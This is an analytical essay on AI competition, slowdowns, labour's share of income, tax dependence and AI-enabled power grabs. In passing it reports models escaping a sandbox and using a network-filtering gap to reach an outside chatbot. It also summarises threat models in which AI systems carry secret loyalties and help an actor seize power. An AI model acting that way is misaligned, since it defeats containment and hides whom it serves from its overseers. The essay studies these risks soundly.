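In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that links its development of more capable models to safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. As the premise predicts, a company that had built its reputation on safety made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

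The rewrite is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed about competition, but it can't show that they were right, because nobody knows what would have happened if they had kept the pledge. Citing competitors is also a convenient way to justify a decision a company wants to make anyway.

Many people inside the industry share the belief, though. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

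Some companies then slowed down without such an effort. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic announced the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 20 September a model in training had used a gap in OpenAI's network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

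OpenAI also held back a finished product. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it confirmed that it was withholding models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slowed releases.

The companies' leaders began to call for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors, except for safety work.

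UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. But smaller-scale research continued, which made up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford a delay better than most companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

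These events rule out the strongest version of the premise, in which a company that slows down loses its place almost at once. OpenAI stopped training twice and was still among the leaders in December. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of choice than OpenAI's pauses, because OpenAI had just suffered embarrassing security failures and had selfish reasons to stop. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, and the February rewrite had left the company freer to continue.

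But the premise is about what happens eventually, and these pauses lasted weeks. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that means three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a typical lead. A company that waited 90 days before using each new model in research, while its rivals did not wait, could lose its whole lead in one generation. This may be why Amodei adopted a 14-day wait at Anthropic but asked Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

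A pause is also not enough to keep humans in charge. A company that delays training until January and then automates its research has only postponed the step that structural writers fear. The waiting period is a closer test of whether companies can keep humans in charge while competing, because it is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build the next one. So far only one company has tried it, and only for two weeks at a time.

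Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. If the count is right, at least one rival kept releasing models while Anthropic held back. It would take another year or so to see whether Google gained much from this.

Companies also help create the pressure they complain about. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier and set an example others have to match, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders are partly responsible for the competition that limits their choices.

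### Slowing down together

In the example of East and West, an enforceable ban on automated police states would let both countries remain open. Similarly, a rule that applied to every AI company would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful. Leaders who would lose too much by slowing down alone may still be able to support such a rule.

They had made little progress by December. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

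Agreements between AI companies carry legal risks. Law360 reports in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition when they publicly agreed to "pace the frontier". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to compete less for the sake of safety could also profit from it. But without an exemption, competition law is one of the pressures that keep the race going, and governments chose that law and can change it.

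The usual argument against a national slowdown is that China would take the lead. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that people often cite the race between the US and China to reject calls for a moratorium. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that American companies have already proven.

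By these estimates, if the leader slowed down, its pursuers would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying public releases might not shrink it at all. The estimates are uncertain, and the advantage of following would disappear if China caught up. Even so, they suggest that the United States could slow down considerably before China overtook it, which weakens the premise in the case where governments rely on it most.

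### If one side wins outright

Competition can constrain leaders only while they have competitors. If one company or state won outright, nobody could displace it for being too kind to its people or for keeping humans in charge. If West conquered East, West's ruler could choose any row of the table, and welfare in both countries could be 12 or 2 depending on what that ruler wanted. Generosity would cost very little in such a rich economy. This is a serious objection to structural accounts, because the winner's character would then matter more than any ruler's ever has.

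AI could produce such a winner by speeding up its own development. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI becomes able to do research ten times as fast. The company makes 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival reaches the same point. If each improvement also speeds up the next one, the gap keeps growing, and the leader might be able to disable its rivals' systems or cut off their supply of chips.

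Japan offers a limited precedent for rule without close rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns finished unifying the country in the early seventeenth century and tightly restricted foreign contact. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then largely abandoned firearms, although its armies had used them on a huge scale. Other historians think he exaggerated, but for over two centuries no enemy forced the shoguns to keep up with European weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years. A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign powers to fear.

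Drago and Laine give two replies. They expect AI to advance more gradually, held back by robotics and a shortage of training data, so that several powers remain. They also warn that people would have no recourse if a single winner were corrupt or a later transfer of power went wrong. The first reply, a forecast from 2025, looks less secure now that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The second is a good reason not to want a single winner, but it supports the objection, because whether the winner was corrupt would matter a great deal if nobody could correct it.

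A better reply is that a ruler without foreign rivals would still have rivals at home. Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means. Coups removed 205 of them and foreign intervention 16. A winner who depended on generals, engineers and security chiefs would have to keep them satisfied. If the winner spent too much on the public and too little on these insiders, they could back someone who promised them more.

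This rivalry would limit the ruler's choices, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone outside the winning coalition. The limit would last only as long as the ruler needed insiders. An automated army and automated data centres that obeyed only the ruler could remove this last structural constraint.

Unless technology prevented it, even a kind ruler would eventually die or step down, and each handover could bring someone worse to power. If every successor had a 90% chance of being decent, the chance that five in a row were decent would be 59%. A good first ruler could improve these odds by sharing power or restoring elections, while a bad one could permanently prevent successors from doing either.

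Competition would also influence who won. A company that ignored safeguards or a state that seized its rivals' chips might be more likely to win, so the winner would probably be more ruthless than the average contender. But two finalists could be equally ruthless about winning and still differ in whether they would give up power afterwards.

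## How far governments and companies still depend on human work

No government or large company can yet do without people, but statistics on income, tax and staffing give some idea of whether that has begun to change. *The Intelligence Curse* would treat it as a warning sign if a government's sources of revenue moved away from the OECD average (11.5% from company taxes in 2022) and towards those of Norway (about 30% from oil) or Saudi Arabia (75%).

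### Labour's share of income

Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half. Domestic corporate profits rose to a record 13.2% of national income, from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

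The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a different measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and excludes government. It was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

The labor share is falling fairly slowly. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an official data series, puts it 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 0.9 percentage points. If it kept falling by 1.6% a year, it would take 43 years to halve. Revisions can be almost half as large as a year's change. For the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a share of 54.1%, while Popular Information later gave 53.7%, presumably because the BLS had revised the figure.

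AI cannot explain most of the fall in labour's share of income, because the fall began in the 1970s. Economists usually blame a mix of cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies. Part of the fall may not be real, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their income in a form that official statistics count as profit.

Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Hindustan Times that AI could already be contributing, because it can do some of the work of highly paid employees. The AI boom also shifts income towards technology companies, which employ few people for their size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

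Pay has grown even as labour's share of income has fallen. Since the end of 2000, American workers' hourly output has risen by 66% and their real hourly pay by 25%. The gap is a good reason to worry about inequality, but the government's financial reason to invest in workers has not obviously weakened.

### Where governments get their money

The average share of tax revenue that OECD countries get from company taxes has hardly changed since the year Drago and Laine used. It was 11.9% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The apparent rise from 11.5% probably comes from a different way of averaging, because company taxes fell slightly as a share of GDP, from 3.9% to 3.8%.

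The table shows what share of tax revenue governments raised from companies, people's incomes and consumption in 2023. The figures exclude non-tax income, such as dividends from state-owned oil companies.

| | Company taxes | Personal income tax and social contributions | Taxes on goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 11.9% | 49.2% | 31.3% |
| United States | 8.6% | 63.5% | 16.6% |
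| Germany | 6.0% | 64.8% | 26.7% |
| Ireland | 21.5% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| Norway | 28.8% | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Colombia | 32.4% | 14.3% | 39.5% |

The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is further from the Norwegian pattern than the average OECD country. It depends on people more than the middle column shows, because people also pay most taxes on goods and services, largely out of their wages. Personal income tax includes some tax on investments, which partly offsets this.

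Newer figures also show little movement towards the curse. Tax revenue in the average OECD country reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and OECD (2025) attributes the increase to higher revenue from labour taxes. Saudi Arabia has become less dependent on oil. Its finance ministry reported that oil provided about 757 billion of the government's 1,259 billion riyals in revenue in 2024, or 60%.

The share of tax that comes from companies is an imperfect measure of how much a government depends on human work. Colombia's share is larger than Norway's, partly because Colombia collects so little tax from individuals, and poorer countries often follow the same pattern. Across 135 jurisdictions, company taxes provided 17.3% of tax revenue in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). These taxes include those paid by companies that rely on many workers, such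 as a supermarket chain that could not make its profit without its 100,000 employees. A better measure would count only taxes from companies that need few workers, but governments don't publish that figure.

The closest available figure is for large multinationals, which paid an average of 47.1% of company tax in 2022, up from 44.4% in 2017, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025). Governments increasingly rely on a few big taxpayers, although many of these companies have large workforces.

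### How much tax AI companies could pay

AI companies are still too small to replace workers as a source of tax. Anthropic had unaudited revenue of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion.

If all $68 billion were taxable profit, which is a very generous assumption, Anthropic would owe about $14.3 billion at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. That is less than 0.3% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Five companies of that size would together provide 1.4%.

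The real amount is much smaller. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. US companies can also set past losses against later profits, which delays their tax payments further.

US national income is about $33 trillion, and governments at all levels take about 25.6% of that in tax, or $8.4 trillion. Company taxes provide about $730 billion of it. To raise the company share to Norway's 28.8%, AI companies would have to pay another $2.4 trillion a year if other taxes stayed the same. They would need $11.4 trillion in taxable profit, about a third of US national income and 168 times Anthropic's current annual revenue.

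However, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. If the $68 billion grew 13-fold twice more and all of it were profit, the share of US tax that comes from companies would rise from 8.6% to about 10.6% after one year and 29% after two. Growth like that is extremely unlikely to continue, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that it could slow. But the example shows that tax statistics might give little warning. Across 131 jurisdictions, the average company share rose by nearly two percentage points in 2022, before AI companies had much revenue, so the first year's increase would look ordinary. The OECD didn't publish its final figures for 2023 until late 2025. With a similar delay, the figures for the first year would come out after the second year had ended.

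Other countries might receive very little of this tax. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can transfer ownership of their digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI models that governments would collect where customers use them. It would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so this exemption would leave much of its revenue untaxed.

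### Ireland's few big taxpayers

Ireland is a useful case because it's a prosperous democracy that gets a large part of its revenue from a few foreign companies. Its Revenue Commissioners reported that ten companies paid 52% of corporation tax in 2023. Since corporation tax made up 21.5% of all tax, those ten companies paid about 11% of all tax, nearly the share that all companies pay in the average OECD country.

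Ireland's low labour share of GDP makes it look misleadingly like an oil state. Kıvanç (2026), in *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53*, gives International Labour Organization figures of 29.6% for Ireland, 30.2% for Saudi Arabia and 53% worldwide. Multinationals record huge profits in Ireland from patents and software that people elsewhere developed, which inflates Irish GDP. Ireland's statistics office therefore publishes an adjusted measure of national income, which is a little under 60% of GDP. Labour's share of that would be about half, close to the world average.

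Relying on a few multinationals for corporate tax has not made the Irish state neglect its people. More than six in ten Irish adults aged 25 to 34 have a degree or similar qualification, one of the highest proportions in the European Union. The state has also begun to save some of the windfall in two public funds. But the multinationals hire many of those graduates, so Ireland still has a financial reason to educate people. Like Norway, it was also a democracy before it had this revenue.

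In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, about €2,400 for every person now living there. Successive Irish governments fought the order until the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2024. They argued that Apple had received no special treatment and that the order damaged Ireland's reputation for stable tax rules. Fighting it may have been a sensible way to protect future revenue, and voters could have punished them for it. Still, structural accounts predict this sort of behaviour, in which an elected government resists collecting tax from one of its biggest taxpayers.

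### Soldiers and officials

Armies still employ large numbers of people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and China about two million. Recent policies in Ukraine and Germany suggest that neither country expects machines to replace its soldiers soon. Ukraine makes drones by the million and has automated more of its fighting than almost any other country, but in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. Germany's parliament passed a law in December 2025 that requires 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service, and the government wants to expand the armed forces from about 180,000 soldiers to around 260,000 by 2035.

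Governments also remain large civilian employers, with about 18% of all workers in the average OECD country. Their headcounts can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the United States, federal employment fell by about 271,000, or 9%, between January and November 2025, according to the BLS, because of a political campaign to shrink the government.

Military headcounts can stay high even after soldiers have lost much of their ability to block orders by refusing them. Suppose an army of 200,000 automates the units that would face protesters but keeps its mechanics, cooks and clerks. Its headcount might fall by only a few per cent, but a ruler could clear protesters from a square without any soldier's consent. A better measure would be the number of people who have to agree before the state can use force, but armies do not publish it.

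### Jobs and hiring in 2026

Drago and Laine's account of pyramid replacement implies that junior jobs would be affected first if companies needed people much less. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined US payroll records. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. By their August 2026 update, employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers.

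Irwin and colleagues describe an earlier version of this result as a 16% rise in unemployment. But the study measured employment in particular occupations, and a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a different job. The title of the 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

Other researchers have found little disruption. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet. They found no clear rise in AI exposure among the unemployed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours. But their data predate AI systems that can work alone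 for hours.

More recent US figures suggest that hiring is weak but layoffs have not surged. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from August, and advertised 7.5 million jobs. In the third quarter, total hours worked rose at an annual rate of 0.1%, while output rose at an annual rate of 3.7%.

These findings are compatible because most firms could still need their experienced staff while some hire fewer beginners, and an effect on a small group of occupations would barely show in national totals. Both the early stages of pyramid replacement and a temporary slump in technology hiring would look like this, though the Stanford study tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing workers within the same firms.

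Anthropic has better access to its own AI than any customer. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Together with Anthropic's reported revenue, the per-employee figures imply that its average workforce grew from about 2,000 to more than 5,000. The company more than doubled its staff even though it needed far fewer people for each dollar it earned. Its sales grew thirteenfold, however, so its hiring is weak evidence about firms that are growing more slowly.

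### How people could lose influence before the figures change

A government could keep its revenue from wages steady for a long time by raising tax rates as the wages shrink. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

*R* = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, 1 − *α* is labour's share, and *ε* is how strongly taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. If *ε* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit is 33% of GDP when labour receives half of all income and 16.7% when it receives 20%. US governments now collect about 16.3% of GDP from personal income tax and social contributions. In principle, they could still collect that much if labour's share fell to 20%, but only by taking more than 80% of people's pay. Voters would hardly accept that, but smaller tax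 increases could hide the early part of a decline in labour's share.

Labour's share of income is also an imperfect measure of how much anyone needs workers. Electricity is a small part of most firms' costs, but those firms would stop operating without it. Similarly, workers could receive only 10% of national income and still be able to halt the economy, if they did the few tasks that machines could not.

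The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose a company pays its staff $30 an hour, and an AI system that could replace them costs $60. The staff can push for a large raise before the company would prefer the AI system. If the system's price falls to $31, the staff may keep their jobs at $30 an hour, and the company's payroll, its tax payments and labour's share of income stay the same. But the staff can now ask for no more than an extra dollar, and a long strike would lead the company to replace them.

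A government official who approves every recommendation from an AI system would still draw a salary and pay income tax. Employment statistics would count that person the same way as an official who makes the decisions, which is one reason some researchers want to measure human influence directly.

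## What a ranking of actors shows and what it misses

Tax and employment statistics show how far a government depends on its people, but not who would benefit if that dependence ended. Some researchers therefore try to work out who could use AI to take power, and which of them would be most likely to succeed.

### How researchers identify likely plotters

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working for the new regime. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar look for people who could use AI to do without this help. The people they consider likely plotters, from company heads to generals, hold positions that could give them control of the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials.

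Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. An institution's leader could insist on AI systems that are personally loyal to him or her. Someone with influence over training could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve their users while working for somebody else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

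Different people could exploit each of these. A president can openly ask for military systems that obey the president, and can present the request as ordinary discipline. The head of an AI company has no such authority but controls how the systems are made. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a chief executive who has AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which builds it into the one after that. If the company became one of the government's few suppliers, its chief executive could eventually control systems in the army and civil service that everyone else believed were loyal to the state.

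To rank these actors, an analyst has to judge how likely each is to try to seize power and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose a head of state has a 4% chance of attempting a coup and would succeed half the time, while a company head has a 10% chance of attempting one and would succeed one time in ten. The head of state is much less likely to try but twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of carrying out a successful coup compared with the company head's 1%.

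AI could make attempts to seize power more likely to work without changing anyone's character. Hadshar notes in a profile for 80,000 Hours that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Whoever runs an organisation that large has to persuade many people that its aims are at least acceptable. A coup may require far fewer people. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, so a plotter might need to control only a small automated force.

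Armies usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this makes her more worried, because an army with little experience of vetting AI could have to deploy it in a hurry when a rival did. If one company were far ahead, its systems might also be the only ones capable of checking its products.

### Power without a coup

Hadshar's profile covers more than the coup report does. She thinks economic forces and damage to public understanding could also concentrate power, whether or not anyone deliberately seizes it.

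A company or country could also gain power economically, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose a company produced 1% of world output and doubled in size every year while everything else grew by 3%. It would produce 99% of world output after about 14 years, without breaking a law or threatening anyone. No company has ever grown like that from such a size, and the 80,000 Hours profile lists many complications that make it less likely, such as the need for a lasting monopoly on the best AI. In a less extreme case, a whole industry could become rich enough to get what it wants from most governments.

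Hadshar calls damage to public understanding "epistemic interference". Some of it would be deliberate, such as an AI-powered lobbying campaign tailored to each member of Congress. But events could also move too fast for people to follow, or AI advisers could favour the companies that built them because nobody had thought carefully about how training might bias them. She considers epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes.

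The routes can reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, confusion makes it hard for opponents to organise, and control of a government brings more wealth and more control over information. Hadshar gives more weight to economic forces and public understanding than Davidson does, although he doesn't dismiss them and she also worries about coups.

The profile includes a fictional scenario in which all this happens to a company called Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of Apex and the company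 it wanted to merge with could openly take over the council, but they don't need to.

A good ranking made in 2029 might well have put Apex's chief executive near the top. But it would have been hard to say when the chief executive took power, or exactly what anyone should have stopped. The company gained influence through a government reorganisation, a supply contract and a lot of slightly biased advice, each of which would have looked fairly harmless by itself.

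### Removing the front-runner

Given a ranking, the obvious remedy seems to be stopping the actor at the top. How much this helps depends on what the others do next.

Suppose five rivals could use AI to seize power, but only one can succeed. Their chances are 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%, so the chance that one of them succeeds is 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones. If the front-runner disappears and nobody takes its place, the total falls to 10%. But if four-fifths of its chance passes to the others, the total falls only to 18%. If the others share those 8 points in proportion to their existing chances, the runner-up's chance rises from 5% to 9%, almost as high as the front-runner's was.

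A measure that halved every rival's chance would lower the total to 10% in either case, because no unrestrained rival would be left to benefit. (This assumes that the halved figures already allow for one rival trying after another has failed.) Such a measure might be much harder to achieve than restraining one actor. But when four-fifths of the front-runner's chance passes to others, cutting everyone's chance by a tenth lowers the total as much as removing the front-runner.

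We can also add a 15% chance that power becomes concentrated, or that humans lose it altogether, without any of the five actors seizing it. We assume that nothing done about the five affects this risk.

| | One of the five seizes power | Total, including the risk with no author |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 20% | 35% |
| Front-runner removed, nobody takes its place | 10% | 25% |
| Front-runner removed, four-fifths of its chance passes to others | 18% | 33% |
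| Every rival's chance halved | 10% | 25% |

Even if a government managed to stop all five actors, it would still face the 15% risk. The ranking omits this risk, although it is larger than the front-runner's, so someone who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the front-runner was the biggest problem.

Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours an example of how power could become concentrated in the United States without a coup. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates those companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the most generous payments, and they are getting richer and see little to complain about. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people believe. The oligarchs make many deliberate choices, but none of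 them has to plan the whole outcome.

Restraining one actor can also directly help another. The 80,000 Hours profile points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for government officials to do so. In the example, if oversight cut the front-runner's chance from 10% to 5% but raised an official's from 5% to 11%, the total would rise from 20% to 21%. Whether the oversight was worthwhile would depend on who supervised the officials.

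An ordering also doesn't show how large the danger is. If public understanding worsened enough to double every rival's chance, the total would rise to 40%, but the order of the five wouldn't change. A ranking that gives probabilities avoids this problem, but most published rankings, including the coup report's list of likely plotters, don't give any.

Publishing a ranking could even make matters worse. Hadshar warns in the profile that people who believe everyone else is trying to take power may try to take it first. That risk is probably small for a general list of offices, which most presidents and chief executives could have worked out themselves. It would be greater for a detailed assessment of which named rival was closest to succeeding.

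### Evidence from leaders who died in office

Rankings are still useful, because it matters who wins if the rivals would behave differently once in power. There is good evidence that national leaders do behave differently, particularly where little restrains them.

It is hard to measure how much leaders matter, because a bad economy can cause a change of leader as well as result from one. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, dealt with this by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 deaths they could use. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

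Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did. On average it neither rose nor fell, as one would expect if some successors were better than the leader who died and others worse. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming, since the probability of seeing changes this large by chance was about 6% in one statistical test and 2% in another.

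The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation between leaders changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy 23% larger after a decade. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for the 22 democratic leaders, though a modest one could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

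Among the autocracies, leaders mattered most where countries had no political parties or no legislature. The samples are tiny, with only nine leaders' deaths in countries without parties. Still, the pattern fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter most when institutions do not constrain them.

The study also tests whether leaders are replaceable, because its method would detect no effect if successors closely resembled the leaders they replaced, however powerful both were. The result therefore implies that the next autocrat often behaves quite differently from the last. The study doesn't explain why leaders seem to matter less in autocracies with parties. A party might restrain its leaders, or it might keep choosing similar ones.

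A structural writer could object that growth is the wrong thing to measure, because two dictators might manage the economy very differently and both cling to power. Jones and Olken's list includes leaders whose deaths were followed by democracy and others whose deaths were followed by more dictatorship. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, while in Syria, Hafez al-Assad's son succeeded him in 2000 and ruled as a dictator until 2024.

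*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same two economists, provides more direct evidence. It compares assassinations of national leaders with failed attempts, assuming that luck largely decides whether an attempt succeeds. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Removing one person therefore sometimes changes how a country is governed, but in most cases the autocracy survived its ruler's death. This is roughly what one would expect if both the person and the position mattered.

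*Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper that estimates the growth contribution of every national leader since 1950, argues that Jones and Olken's work shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader, which is what citizens and foreign governments usually need to know. Predicting who would abuse powers that no leader has yet held must be harder than judging a past leader's effect on growth. The evidence therefore supports paying attention to individuals more strongly than it supports any specific ranking of how dangerous they are.

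### Why the choice of leader may start to matter more

If leaders matter most where constraints are weak, and AI weakens constraints, the trend structural writers describe should make the choice of leader more important. If a president had an automated army, their scruples might be the only limit left. Structural forces would then have left one person free to ignore them, as they would a company or state with no remaining rivals.

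Jones and Olken's results suggest that AI might also do this by making governments more capable. They found no clear leader effects in the poorest countries, even among autocrats, and speculate that weak states may be unable to carry out what their leaders want. An autocrat who could buy competent AI officials would no longer have this problem. The ruler of a poor country might then do far more good or harm than before.

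AI might also make a leader's influence last longer. Jones and Olken could measure the effect of leaders because leaders die, and their policies often change soon afterwards. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values permanently. Spain was able to change course after 36 years of Franco, but a country might not be able to if its courts, police and army kept following a dead ruler's instructions.

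Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a leader surrounded by such systems may not really be in charge. If so, the leader's character would matter less and the design of the systems more. But somebody still has to decide what the systems are loyal to, and it matters a lot whether a president, a chief executive or a parliament makes that decision.

The way people gain power may also affect what sort of people gain it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that coups could favour people who lack empathy or enjoy cruelty, since someone willing to seize power may well have other bad traits. In her profile, she allows that a competent person might instead take power reluctantly to avoid an even more dangerous race, but she doesn't think this is likely.

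If this selection effect makes most successful plotters equally callous, it matters a great deal whether a coup succeeds but much less which plotter wins. A list of likely plotters would then help to prevent a coup but would be of little use for choosing between them.

### One ruler and the question of when to intervene

Another of Hadshar's arguments for concentrating on power grabs is that rule by one person might be much worse than rule by a few hundred, because a single dictator could have very strange values or never reflect on whether those values were right. It is also hard for one person to gain sole control without a power grab, since economic forces tend to enrich a company or an industry, which usually has many owners and managers who can disagree. So if rule by one person is the outcome to fear most, power grabs are the most important thing to prevent.

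The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much worse one ruler would be than several hundred. A few hundred people with similar backgrounds and interests might agree about most things, including that they should share little with everyone else. They could also be harder to remove than a dictator, who has to worry about a coup by close allies. And if the goal is to prevent any small group from gaining unchecked power, an oligarchy that arises without a coup is also a failure.

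Hadshar is unsure when to intervene, even if power grabs are the main danger. At a late stage there is an identifiable plotter to stop, but earlier there may be only a slow weakening of courts, legislatures and other checks, which could later help whoever is in the best position to seize power.

Germany between the wars shows why ranking likely dictators is difficult. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, so a ranking made that summer would probably have placed Adolf Hitler near the bottom, if it had included him. From 1930, German chancellors governed increasingly by presidential emergency decree instead of through parliament. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and within a month used another emergency decree to suspend basic civil liberties.

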